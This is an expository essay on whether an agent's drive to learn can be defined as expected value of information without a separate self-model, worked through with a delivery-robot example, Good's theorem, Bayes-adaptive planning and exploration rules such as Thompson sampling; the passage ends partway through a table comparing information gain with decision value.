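# Can a drive to learn be specified as expected value of information, without a separate model of the self?

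## What the question asks, and three senses of a model of oneself

Expected value of information is a quantity from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It measures how much better an agent can expect to do, by its own standard of success, if it learns something before deciding instead of deciding at once. An engineer can turn this quantity into a drive to learn by having a machine estimate it for each available opportunity to learn and take the one with the highest estimate. It is less clear whether the machine must represent itself to make these estimates.

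Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has a free hour before its next round. It can practise opening a heavy fire door, which it often fails to do. It can experiment by riding the goods lift to find out whether the lift is faster than the ramp. Or it can read a file that lists the week's room changes. Each option takes the full hour and could make tomorrow's deliveries quicker. A good choice seems to depend on facts about the building and also on facts about the robot, such as how bad it is at opening doors, what it would do after reading the file, and whether the lift could damage it. A designer may have to build a model of the robot to supply those facts, or the robot's ordinary system for forming beliefs and making decisions may already contain them.

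Interest in the question comes partly from arguments about what advanced AI would be like. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "value of information" to name the useful part of what curiosity does in people, and argues that a mind could do that work by calculation, without human-like delight in discovery. The essay treats the term as describing a role that many kinds of mind could fill. If that is right, a drive to learn might need much less of a human-like self than human curiosity suggests. But self-representation differs from feeling. A robot that tracks its own battery charge represents a fact about itself, and nobody supposes that it therefore feels anything.

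### The basic terms

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The definition is deliberately loose, and even a pocket calculator fits it, though according to the chapter, viewing a calculator as an agent doesn't help us understand it.

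Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's standard. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome will follow, it multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. Suppose the robot gives the fire door a 0.6 chance of opening, and that success saves ten minutes while failure wastes five. The expected saving is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 minutes, so a robot that values only time should try the door unless another route has a higher expected saving. The 0.6 is a degree of belief based on the robot's information, so another robot with the same arm but a longer record of attempts might assign a different probability.

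Russell and Norvig recommend scoring an agent on the states of its environment. They warn against scoring it on its opinion of its own performance, because it could then get a perfect score by deluding itself. This warning matters for a drive to learn because a designer may well be tempted to reward the machine's own estimate of how much it has learned.

A belief state is the agent's current probabilities over possible states of the world, which it revises as it makes observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. At the start the robot assigns one third to each square except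 the goal. It moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started in square two, it would probably have reached the goal and seen it, so it probably did not start there. The new belief state is 0.10 for square one, 0.45 for square two (reached from square one) and 0.45 for square four (where the robot would have stayed if it had started there and hit the wall). After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is in square four.

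The arithmetic relies on a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the results of its actions. In the row of squares, this is the list of move probabilities and of what each square looks like. Real systems are more complicated, and researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that they apply it to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict actions along with observations. Zhu defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making.

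A training activity is anything an agent can do in order to learn, such as making an observation, running an experiment, practicing, or training on a set of examples. The term describes an action's purpose, not a special kind of action. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to gain information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also delays its arrival, and a robot that crashes into a dead end also learns that the route is blocked.

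Several other quantities compete with expected value of information as measures of what a training activity brings:

- Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, measured in bits, whether or not it bears on any decision.
- Prediction error is how far an observation differs from what the world model predicted.
- Learning progress is the change in competence or predictive accuracy that practice produces.

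*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) proposes a different kind of standard, which judges experience by how much it helps the agent build an explicit world model that predicts the results of actions and is useful for choosing later ones. These measures can rank the robot's three options differently, so "a drive to learn" isn't well defined until a designer picks a measure.

### Learning about the world and becoming more skilled

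Reading the file of room changes alters the robot's beliefs but not its abilities. Practising on the door can change both. After twenty attempts the robot has a better estimate of how often it succeeds, which is information about itself, and it may also succeed more often, which is skill. A test that leaves its skill unchanged improves only the estimate, and a robot that keeps no record of its attempts could become more skilled without changing its beliefs about its success rate.

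The difference matters because, in the textbook account, information is valuable when it improves the choice among actions whose effects stay fixed, whereas practice changes those effects. An hour of practice at the door might be very valuable even if the robot already knew its current success rate exactly.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise reward. Research on intrinsic motivation studies rewards that the agent generates from its own experience instead of receiving them for an assigned task, and it covers gains in both knowledge and ability. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) sort the methods into surprise, novelty and skill learning. Surprise and novelty concern what the agent knows or has met before, while skill learning concerns what it can do. The paper reports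 that these methods usually use a weighted sum of the intrinsic reward and the task reward. A drive based on expected value of information doesn't need the extra term, because it derives the worth of learning from whatever the agent already values.

The boundary between knowledge and skill is harder to draw in a neural network, because the network may use the same parameters to predict outcomes and to select actions. Adjusting those parameters on a set of training examples can then improve prediction and action together, with no separate steps of learning a fact and then acquiring an ability.

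### Three things a "model of oneself" can mean

A **model of one's own competence** represents what the agent can predict or do now, and how practice would change that. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) built part of one in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*. Their agent moves around a simulated room and pushes objects. One neural network, the world model, learns how the agent's actions relate to what it sees. A second network, which they call the self-model, takes recent images and a proposed action and predicts how large the world model's errors will be over the next several steps. The agent favours actions with large predicted errors. This self-model estimates where prediction currently fails, but not how much practice would help, which is what the delivery robot would need to know about the door.

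A **model of one's own later reasoning** represents how the agent will update its beliefs and make choices in future. The file of room changes is useful only if the robot will later take different routes depending on what it read. If the planning software ignores the file, the hour is wasted, however accurate the file is. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that long-term planning requires an agent to model its later actions and have some trust in its future goals and reasoning. A formal example is Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as uncertain of its own policy, or rule for choosing actions, as well as of its environment. Self-AIXI therefore assigns probabilities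 to its own future actions.

A **model of oneself as part of the world** represents the agent as a physical thing that events can damage, alter or switch off. The robot's model would include the possibility that the lift doors crush its arm, or that a technician replaces its software during the free hour. Demski and Garrabrant explain the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He may choose moves for their value of information, to rule out games he might be playing, but he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it. In the most extreme formal version, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment.

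An agent in Emmy's situation cannot have a complete model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a model would have to be as big as the whole agent, so it could not fit inside the agent's head. Anyone who asks whether a learner needs a self-model must therefore mean a partial one, and has to say which facts it should contain.

A design can have one of these models without the others. Haber and colleagues' agent predicts its own errors but does not model damage to itself, and Alexei can plan his later moves without considering his body. The three can also overlap. In Haber's system, errors more than one step ahead depend on what the agent does in the meantime, so the self-model has to average over the agent's future choices. A network built to track competence therefore also captures something about later behaviour, even though it has no separate component for that purpose.

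### What "separate" adds

A self-model is separate if the design holds any of these three representations in a dedicated component, rather than leaving it implicit in the belief state, the world model or the decision rule. Haber's self-model is separate because it has its own parameters and training objective, and an engineer could delete it and still have a working world model.

The design represents two facts about the robot in the row of squares, and neither has its own component. The belief state represents the robot's location, in the same list of probabilities that would represent the position of a chair. The world model contains the 0.9 chance that a move succeeds, which is a measure of how reliably the robot moves. The 0.9 never changes, so the robot cannot consider how practice would raise it. A designer could treat the success rate as another uncertain and changeable feature of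 the world, or could build a unit to monitor it, but only the monitoring unit would be a separate self-model.

Even the agent's body can enter as an ordinary variable. Zhu assumes a fixed body for simplicity, then observes that one could add a variable for embodiment on which the available actions and observations, the dynamics and the policy would all depend. The number of components is to some extent the engineer's choice. Write *h* for the history so far, *a* for the next action and *o* for the observation that follows. Then

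p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) × p(o | h, a),

where p(a | h) is the policy and p(o | h, a) is the world model. One network can learn the joint distribution on the left, or two networks can learn the factors on the right. If both approaches learn perfectly, they represent the same probabilities.

A stronger result shows how much a system can represent without a dedicated part. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that recovers an approximation of that model from the agent's policy alone. The proof assumes a fully observable, finite environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it beyond those conditions. Both results concern models of the environment,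 so whether the recovered model includes a fact about the agent depends on whether the environment's states include that fact.

### Specification and implementation

A specification states what an agent should maximise, and an implementation is what a machine actually computes. Computer scientists make a related distinction between an agent function, which assigns an action to every possible sequence of perceptions, and the agent program that produces those actions. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. A table of its agent function is infinite unless the sequences have a maximum length. The program is one line: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square. Both describe the same behaviour, but only the program shows whether the vacuum cleaner contains a component for detecting dirt.

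The gap is wide for any demanding specification. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility at every instant given its information. They note that no such agent exists for non-trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time. A chess program that is rational only in the sense of eventually finding the right move may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The gap is wider still for AIXI, which no computer could run even in principle.

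So a self-model can appear in the implementation without appearing in the specification, or the reverse. A designer might specify the delivery robot's drive using only beliefs, actions and utility. The robot doesn't have time to work through everything the file might contain, so the engineer adds a network that predicts where the robot's beliefs are poor. That network is a separate self-model that appears only in the implementation. Another specification might refer explicitly to the robot's future skill, but the designer might work out the best choice in advance and install a fixed rule to practise on the door whenever an hour is free. The program would then contain no representation of the robot's skill.

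Russell and Subramanian favour a standard that links the two levels, which they call bounded optimality. An agent meets it when its program is the best one for the machine that runs it and the environment it faces. The machine's speed and memory are part of the specification, so the designer has to take account of them, but the best program need not contain any record of them.

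## Computing the value of training activities, singly and in sequence

The method for calculating the value of information comes from statistics, where people used it to decide whether one more survey or clinical trial was worth its cost. A designer can apply it to the delivery robot with almost no changes.

### The procedure

To value the training activities open to an agent, a designer works through eight steps.

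1. List the decisions that the agent will face later, and its possible actions in each.
2. Write down the agent's beliefs about whatever those decisions depend on.
3. List the training activities that it could do now.
4. For each activity, predict the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
5. For each outcome, work out what the agent would believe after seeing it.
6. Find the best action under those new beliefs, and its expected utility.
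7. Average these expected utilities, giving each outcome a weight equal to its probability.
8. Subtract the expected utility of deciding now, and then subtract the cost of the activity.

The agent does the activity with the highest result, or none if every result is below zero.

Suppose the robot has to use one route all day tomorrow, because the building manager must know in the morning whether to reserve the goods lift. Method A is to take the ramp, which gets 60% of deliveries there on time. Method B is to take the lift, which gets 90% there on time if it gives priority to the robot's calls and 30% if it doesn't. The robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to its calls having priority. An on-time delivery has a utility of 1 and a late one has a utility of 0, so the expected utility of a delivery is its probability of being on time.

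The lift's chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 and the ramp's is 0.6, so if the robot decides now, it picks the ramp.

Suppose the robot makes one trial run in the lift during its free hour. The run succeeds with probability 0.54. A success raises the probability of priority to 0.36/0.54, or two thirds, which raises the lift's chance of success to 0.70, so the robot switches to the lift. A failure, with probability 0.46, lowers the probability of priority to about 0.09 and the lift's chance of success to about 0.35, so the robot stays with the ramp. The robot can therefore expect 0.54 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.654, which makes one trial worth 0.654 − 0.6 = 0.054 per later delivery. All of that value comes from a successful trial, because after a failure the robot does what it would have done anyway.

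If a technician could tell the robot whether the lift gives it priority, the robot would take the lift when it does and the ramp when it doesn't. Its expected value would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, so perfect information is worth 0.12 per delivery. No amount of testing can be worth more than that, so a designer can rule out any test that would sacrifice more value than this without further analysis.

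The robot can compare different activities by measuring each in extra on-time deliveries. With twenty deliveries tomorrow, a trial run of the lift is worth 20 × 0.054 = 1.08 extra on-time deliveries. Suppose five more parcels are going to offices that may have moved, each with probability 0.3, and a parcel taken to an old address is always late. Reading the file of room changes would then be worth 5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the robot should test the lift. If only ten deliveries depended on the choice of route, the trial run would be worth 0.54 and the robot should read the file. The calculation leaves out the fire door because practice there would change the robot's skill.

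### The formula

Statisticians call the value of an imperfect observation the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. For a training activity *e*,

EVSI(e) = Σ<sub>o</sub> p(o | e) max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ | o, e) u(a, θ) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ) u(a, θ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *θ* is the unknown fact that matters to the later decision, here whether the lift gives the robot priority.
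- *p(θ)* is the agent's present belief about that fact.
- *o* is an outcome that the activity might produce, and *p(o | e)* is its probability.
- *p(θ | o, e)* is what the agent would believe after seeing that outcome.
- *a* is an action in the later decision, here the ramp or the lift.
- *u(a, θ)* is the utility of that action if *θ* is the truth.

Σ means "add up over all the possibilities" and max means "take the largest". The net value of the activity is EVSI(e) − c(e), where c(e) is its cost in the same units as utility. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define the value of an information source as the best payoff with the source minus the best payoff without it. This difference is the most an agent should be willing to pay for the source, as the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* point out.

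When an activity has too many possible outcomes to list, a program can draw a few thousand at random, update on each, record the expected utility of the best action, and average the results.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by looking at extra evidence before deciding, provided that looking does not itself reduce utility. The proof answered a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus everything else the bettor knows. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so he asked why a bettor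 should prefer the figure based on more evidence.

The proof is short. Define

g(a, o) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ) p(o | θ) u(a, θ),

which is the amount that outcome *o* contributes to the agent's expected utility if the agent responds to it with action *a*. By Bayes' rule, the expected utility of learning first is Σ<sub>o</sub> max<sub>a</sub> g(a, o). The expected utility of deciding now is max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>o</sub> g(a, o), since an agent that decides now takes the same action whatever the outcome would have been. Let *a*\* be the best action for an agent that decides now. For every outcome, max<sub>a</sub> g(a, o) is at least as large as g(a\*, o), because *a*\* is one of the actions over which the maximum runs. Adding these inequalities over all the outcomes gives the theorem. The two sides are equal only when *a*\* is still a best action after every outcome that could occur.

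For one trial of the lift, the values of g are:

| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.600 |
| Lift | 0.378 | 0.162 | 0.540 |
| Best in each column | 0.378 | 0.276 | 0.654 |

An agent that learns before deciding can pick the larger number in each column instead of committing to a whole row, so it can't do worse than the best row. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rules. If it can set the best rule for each state, total income will be at least as high as under any single national rule.

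Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents the same fact as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability of priority, and the vertical axis shows the expected utility of the best route. The line stays flat at 0.6 until the probability reaches 0.5, because the ramp is better below that, and then climbs to 0.9. A trial replaces the robot's present belief of 0.4 with either two thirds or 0.09, and the weighted average of the two is 0.4. Because the line bends only upward, the weighted average of its heights at the two new beliefs can't be below its height at 0.4. The value of the trial is the difference between that average and the height at 0.4.

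Good had many forerunners. Leonard Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and Torsell notes that Good acknowledged Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose 1961 book treats the value of sampling information. Ronald Howard published a similar account in 1966, calling it information value theory. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell finds another in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson considered a person who makes a series of bets and showed that having more evidence never lowers the sum of the expected gains. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the theorem to uncertain evidence. This matters for robots because a blurred camera image may make it likely, but not certain, that the lift doors are open.

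Good's theorem depends on assumptions about how the agent will update and choose. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that its conclusion does not always hold, for reasons related to such assumptions.

### Why valuing one trial at a time fails

Suppose the robot has heard complaints about the lift and gives priority a probability of only 0.2. The lift's chance of success is now 0.42. After one successful trial, the probability of priority rises to about 0.43 and the lift's chance of success to about 0.56, which is still below the ramp's 0.6. After a failed trial, the lift's chance of success falls. The robot will use the ramp after either result, so one trial has zero value.

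Two trials have positive value. Both succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.234. If they do, the probability of priority rises to about 0.69, the lift's chance of success is about 0.715, and the robot switches to the lift. The expected gain is 0.234 × 0.115, or about 0.027 per later delivery.

The reason is easier to see in odds. Each success triples the odds that the lift gives priority, because success is three times as likely with priority as without it. The lift becomes the better route once the odds pass one to one. A robot that starts at 0.4 has odds of two to three, and one success raises them to two to one. A robot that starts at 0.2 has odds of one to four. One success raises them only to three to four, and a second raises them to nine to four. In this example, a single trial is worthless to any robot that starts below 0.25.

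A robot that values trials one at a time and skips those worth nothing will never test the lift, even if two trials would give it 27 extra on-time arrivals over the thousand deliveries it expects to make. Similarly, if it values each half of a door code separately, it will learn neither half, because neither opens the door alone.

Adding up single values can also overstate the value of a sequence. For the robot that starts at 0.4, one trial is worth 0.054 but two are worth 0.081, less than twice as much, because the trials partly repeat each other.

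The more doubtful robot, which starts at 0.2, can stop if its first trial fails, because one later success would not change its decision. Running a second trial only if the first succeeds has the same value as always running two, but takes only 1.42 trials on average. To find plans like this, the robot has to consider what it would do after each possible result.

### Planning over belief states

Now drop the rule that the robot must choose one route for the whole day. It can choose before every delivery, and it sees how each one turns out. Every ride in the lift is then both a delivery and a trial. Let V<sub>n</sub>(q) be the largest number of on-time deliveries that the robot can expect when *n* remain and priority has probability *q*. The lift's chance of success is s = 0.3 + 0.6q. Write q<sup>+</sup> for the robot's belief after a successful ride and q<sup>−</sup> for its belief after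 a failed one. Then V<sub>0</sub> = 0 and

V<sub>n</sub>(q) = max { 0.6 + V<sub>n−1</sub>(q), s + s V<sub>n−1</sub>(q<sup>+</sup>) + (1 − s) V<sub>n−1</sub>(q<sup>−</sup>) }.

The left-hand option is to take the ramp, where the robot learns nothing about the lift. The right-hand option is to take the lift, after which the robot continues with a changed belief. The robot solves the equation backwards, starting from the last delivery.

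With two deliveries left and a belief of 0.4, riding the lift first gives 0.54 + 0.654 = 1.194, just below the 1.2 expected from using the ramp twice. With three left, the lift gives 1.875 against 1.8, so the robot should try it. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.2, it should try the lift when at least eight deliveries remain. The equation contains no bonus for curiosity. Riding the lift is probably worse than using the ramp for the current delivery, but it becomes the best choice because what the robot learns can improve its later choices.

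Researchers call the general version a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and the agent knows the probabilities. In the Bayes-adaptive version it is uncertain about them, and its belief about them becomes part of the state. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation

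V\*(s, b) = max<sub>a</sub> ( R(s, a) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, b, a) V\*(s′, b′) ),

where *s* now stands for the physical state, *b* for the agent's belief about how the world works, R(s, a) for the immediate reward, and *b′* for the belief that Bayes' rule produces once the agent sees the next state *s′*. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that solves this equation plans over changes in its own beliefs as well as changes in the world, as *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) puts it.

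The lift example assumes that the lift's settings stay fixed. If they drift, an old trial can lose its value. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) studies someone who observes a changing state several times before making one final decision. In some environments, observations made too far in advance add nothing. If the state has not yet settled into its long-run pattern, an extra period of observation can even do harm, because the state becomes less predictable in the meantime. Good's theorem still holds for an observation that takes no time, but the world may change while someone waits for another observation.

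Exact planning of this kind is infeasible for almost any realistic problem. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) gives two reasons. The agent can't tabulate its possible beliefs, because they form a continuous or unbounded set, and to predict each next state it must average over every model of the world it still thinks possible. With a fixed starting belief and a limited number of steps, only finitely many later beliefs are reachable, but according to *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) the computation still grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with ten actions and ten possible observations has 100 possible action-observation pairs at each step, and 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of them over ten steps. The lift problem is easy only because it has one unknown with two possible values, and the robot can summarise its history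 by counting successes and failures.

### Approximations

The approximation that takes the least computation is the myopic, or one-step, value of information, in which the agent assumes that it will learn one more thing and then stop. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to an agent that has to give up some reward to see its rewards. For each action in each state, the method compares how well the agent would do with and without knowing the reward, and ignores any later information gathering. It also uses the value of knowing the reward exactly, instead of the value of one noisy sample. This avoids one of the failures in the lift example. For the robot that starts at 0.2, perfect information is worth 0.06 per delivery while a single trial is worth nothing, so a robot that used the perfect-information figure would not reject the lift. But it might run a single trial at a loss and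 then stop.

The knowledge gradient is a one-step rule for choosing among alternatives whose average results are unknown. It scores each alternative by how much one more measurement of it is expected to raise the estimated value of the best alternative. A trial of the lift scores 0.054 starting from a belief of 0.4 but zero starting from a belief of 0.2, so the rule shares the weakness of one-step valuation. A designer can correct this by scoring a block of repeated trials and dividing the score by the number of trials. Starting from a belief of 0.2, a block of two scores 0.0135 per trial.

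Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, skips the calculation of value. The agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs, acts as if it were the real one, updates those beliefs on what happens, and draws again. A robot that starts at 0.2 would ride the lift on a fifth of its deliveries at first, so it would eventually find out about the priority setting. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a related method that draws several models, solves each one, and chooses among the resulting actions by probability.

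Posterior sampling undervalues activities whose only benefit is information. In each imagined world the robot already knows where every office is, so spending an hour reading the file of room changes appears to have no benefit. The robot would never read it, even if it were very unsure of the addresses.

Tree search stays closer to the full problem. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) simulates many possible futures from the current belief and builds them into a tree. It saves much computation by not reapplying Bayes' rule at each simulated step, and the paper proves that the method's choices approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows without limit. *Learning is planning* (2012) instead aims for near-optimal behaviour on all but a limited number of steps, which an agent can achieve efficiently in many situations.

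Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, weighs a sacrifice now against what it teaches. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, build on it. The agent chooses its actions, at random if need be, to minimise

(expected shortfall from the best action)² ÷ (information gain about which action is best).

When the belief is 0.4, riding the lift sacrifices little and reveals a lot, so the rule selects it every time. When the belief is 0.2, riding the lift on one delivery in three gives the smallest ratio.

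When the robot can choose before each delivery, the rules start out with the following behaviour in the lift example:

| Rule | Belief of 0.4 in priority | Belief of 0.2 in priority |
|---|---|---|
| One-step value | Lift if at least three deliveries remain | Never the lift |
| Full planning | Lift if at least three deliveries remain | Lift if at least eight deliveries remain |
| Posterior sampling | Lift 40% of the time | Lift 20% of the time |
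| Information-directed sampling | Lift every time | Lift a third of the time |

The two sampling rules, at least in these basic forms, ignore how many deliveries are left. Both could send the robot into the lift on its last delivery, when it will have no use for what it learns. So a designer who uses one of these rules gives the robot a tendency to explore, but doesn't make it calculate the expected value of information.

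### Deciding what is worth learning

All of these methods take for granted what the agent is trying to learn, usually the best action. In a rich environment, that may be far too much to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of learning to play Go perfectly on a mobile phone. A sensible designer would accept weaker play in return for a much easier learning problem. Arumugam and Van Roy call what the agent sets out to learn its learning target, and they want the agent to compute a good target for itself.

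To do this they borrow from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how far one can shrink a file if one tolerates some loss of quality. The environment takes the place of the original file and the learning target takes the place of the compressed copy. The agent looks for the target that requires the least information while keeping the loss within a limit:

R(D) = min I(E; χ), subject to E[d(E, χ)] ≤ D.

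I(E; χ) is the amount of information about the environment E that an agent must obtain to identify the target χ. The function d measures how much performance the agent gives up by aiming at χ instead of the best behaviour, D is the largest average loss allowed, and E[ ] means an average. In practice the designer chooses a number β that sets the trade-off between information and performance. As β grows, the target approaches the best action.

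At each step, the agent recomputes the target from its current beliefs and then uses information-directed sampling to look for it. Arumugam and Van Roy tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. They used 50 options and averaged the results over ten runs. The new method did better than an earlier one that pursued computed targets by posterior sampling, and the gap widened as β rose. Lower values of β brought small gains over ordinary information-directed sampling when payoffs were either 0 or 1, but none when payoffs followed a bell curve. Arumugam and Van Roy call the results sanity checks and leave the extension from single actions to whole policies for later work.

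How much performance an agent should give up depends partly on its own limits, such as the speed of the phone. In the basic method, the designer accounts for those limits when choosing the number β, and the agent never represents them. In the best-performing version for learning an optimal policy, the agent resets β at each step using the ratio that information-directed sampling already computes. That ratio comes from the agent's beliefs about the environment, so adjusting β doesn't require a separate self-model either. Arumugam and Van Roy say it is unclear when this way of setting β is correct.

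Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, ask instead how much information an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. They call the minimum the bit-equivalent of that reward. For the robot's two routes it can't exceed one bit, because one bit is enough to specify "ramp" or "lift". The robot might gain far more than one bit by recording the lift's speed to ten decimal places, but the extra digits couldn't improve its choice of route. Zhu and Van Roy prove that in several standard bandit problems an agent eventually runs out of useful things to learn in this sense, including some in which it can gather unlimited information.

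They also construct a problem in which there is always more to learn. An action is any finite selection from an endless list of features, each of which probably lowers the reward but may raise it. Posterior sampling fails on this problem because infinitely many features are worth selecting in any world it samples, so no finite selection is best. A variant of posterior sampling does keep learning indefinitely, which suggests that an agent in a large enough world needs some way to limit what it tries to learn at any one time.

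A simpler approach replaces the computed target with an aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that scores each action by multiplying how far the action exceeds or falls short of that level by its share of past trials. An action above the level becomes more attractive the more often the agent has used it, so the agent settles on it. When every action falls short, heavily used ones score worst and the agent tries others. If the robot's aspiration level were 0.5, the ramp would meet it, and the robot might never discover a much better lift. The paper shows that when the level is too high, the agent doesn't settle on an action.

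### Why the belief state might be enough

The calculation for the lift used the probability of priority, the chance of success on each route, a score for deliveries, and a rule that picks the route with the highest expected score. It had no component for describing the robot.

This generalises to an argument that a drive to learn can be specified as expected value of information without a separate model of the self. An ideal Bayesian agent's belief state contains everything in its history that bears on what will happen next. Two robots with the same belief state, abilities and goals should make the same plan, even if one learned by riding the lift and the other by reading the maintenance log. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) traces results on when a belief state supports optimal control to Åström's work in 1965 and to later work by Kaelbling and colleagues. If the belief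 state is sufficient for choosing actions, it is sufficient for choosing training activities, because those are actions too.

The calculation does rely on facts about the agent, but the designer can leave them where they already are:

- **What it doesn't know** is in the spread of its probabilities. A belief of 0.4 in priority already tells the planner that the robot is unsure, and a separate note that it is ignorant about lifts would add nothing.
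- **What it can do** is in the world model, in the figures 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, just as the move probabilities were for the robot in the row of squares. The same formula applies if the robot is unsure of its success rate on the ramp.
- **How it will learn** is in the probabilities of each observation under each possibility, together with Bayes' rule.
- **How it will choose** is in the "max" that comes after the update.
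- **What it wants, and for how long,** is in the utility function and in the number of deliveries left or the discount factor.

The robot has to predict its own future beliefs, and in a sense this is already a model of itself. But it makes the prediction by running its ordinary updating rule on an observation it hasn't yet made, and then running its ordinary decision rule on the result. A chess program does something similar when it looks several moves ahead. It assumes that at each of its future turns it will pick the move with the highest score, and it finds that move with the procedure it will use when the turn comes, so it doesn't need a second program that describes how it plays. The tree search for Bayes-adaptive problems doesn't even compute the agent's later beliefs at each simulated step, and uses the simulated histories in their place.

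Ahmed and Salow support part of this argument with the example of Chrysippus' dog, which reaches a place where three paths meet, smells that its quarry didn't take two of them, and sets off down the third. The dog's choice is rational given its belief, even though it doesn't know that it has beliefs, so an agent can act well on its beliefs without representing them as its own. Valuing information demands more, because Good's proof, as Ahmed and Salow note, requires the agent to know in advance that it will update by Bayes' rule. Skyrms adds that the agent must also be certain that it will then choose the best action.

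An ideal agent meets these requirements by construction, because it imagines its future using the same rules it will actually follow. If a designer has to replace some of those rules with shortcuts, the two sets of rules may no longer match. For example, if a robot valued a trial with the full formula but then chose its route by posterior sampling, it would use the lift after a successful trial only two times in three. The "max" in the formula is correct only for a robot that always chooses the route with the highest expected value.

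## Useful information or information for its own sake

The lift calculation scored a trial by the extra on-time deliveries it could bring. A designer could instead reward the robot for learning itself, even if the knowledge never affects a delivery. The two approaches can lead the robot to choose different training activities even when its beliefs are the same.

### Bits and deliveries

To calculate information gain, a designer needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy,

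H(θ) = −Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ) log<sub>2</sub> p(θ),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a fact the agent is sure of. The information gain of a training activity *e* is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

IG(e) = H(θ) − Σ<sub>o</sub> p(o | e) H(θ | o, e).

A robot that gives priority a probability of 0.4 has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about it. A successful trial of the lift would leave 0.92 bits, and a failed one would leave 0.43. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.69 bits, so one trial is expected to reduce the uncertainty by about 0.28 bits.

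Suppose a playing card is face down on a desk and is equally likely to be red or black. Turning it over provides one bit of information, but no delivery depends on the colour, so the expected value of that bit is zero. A robot will turn over the card if it maximises information gain, but will test the lift if it maximises expected value of information.

Some information is worth more than its size in bits suggests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the ramp will be closed tomorrow, a sign beside it shows whether it will be, and parcels sent up a closed ramp always arrive late. Reading the sign provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, but it has some value because the robot would use the lift if the ramp were closed.

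| Training activity | Information gain | Value per later delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Turning over the card | 1 bit | 0 |
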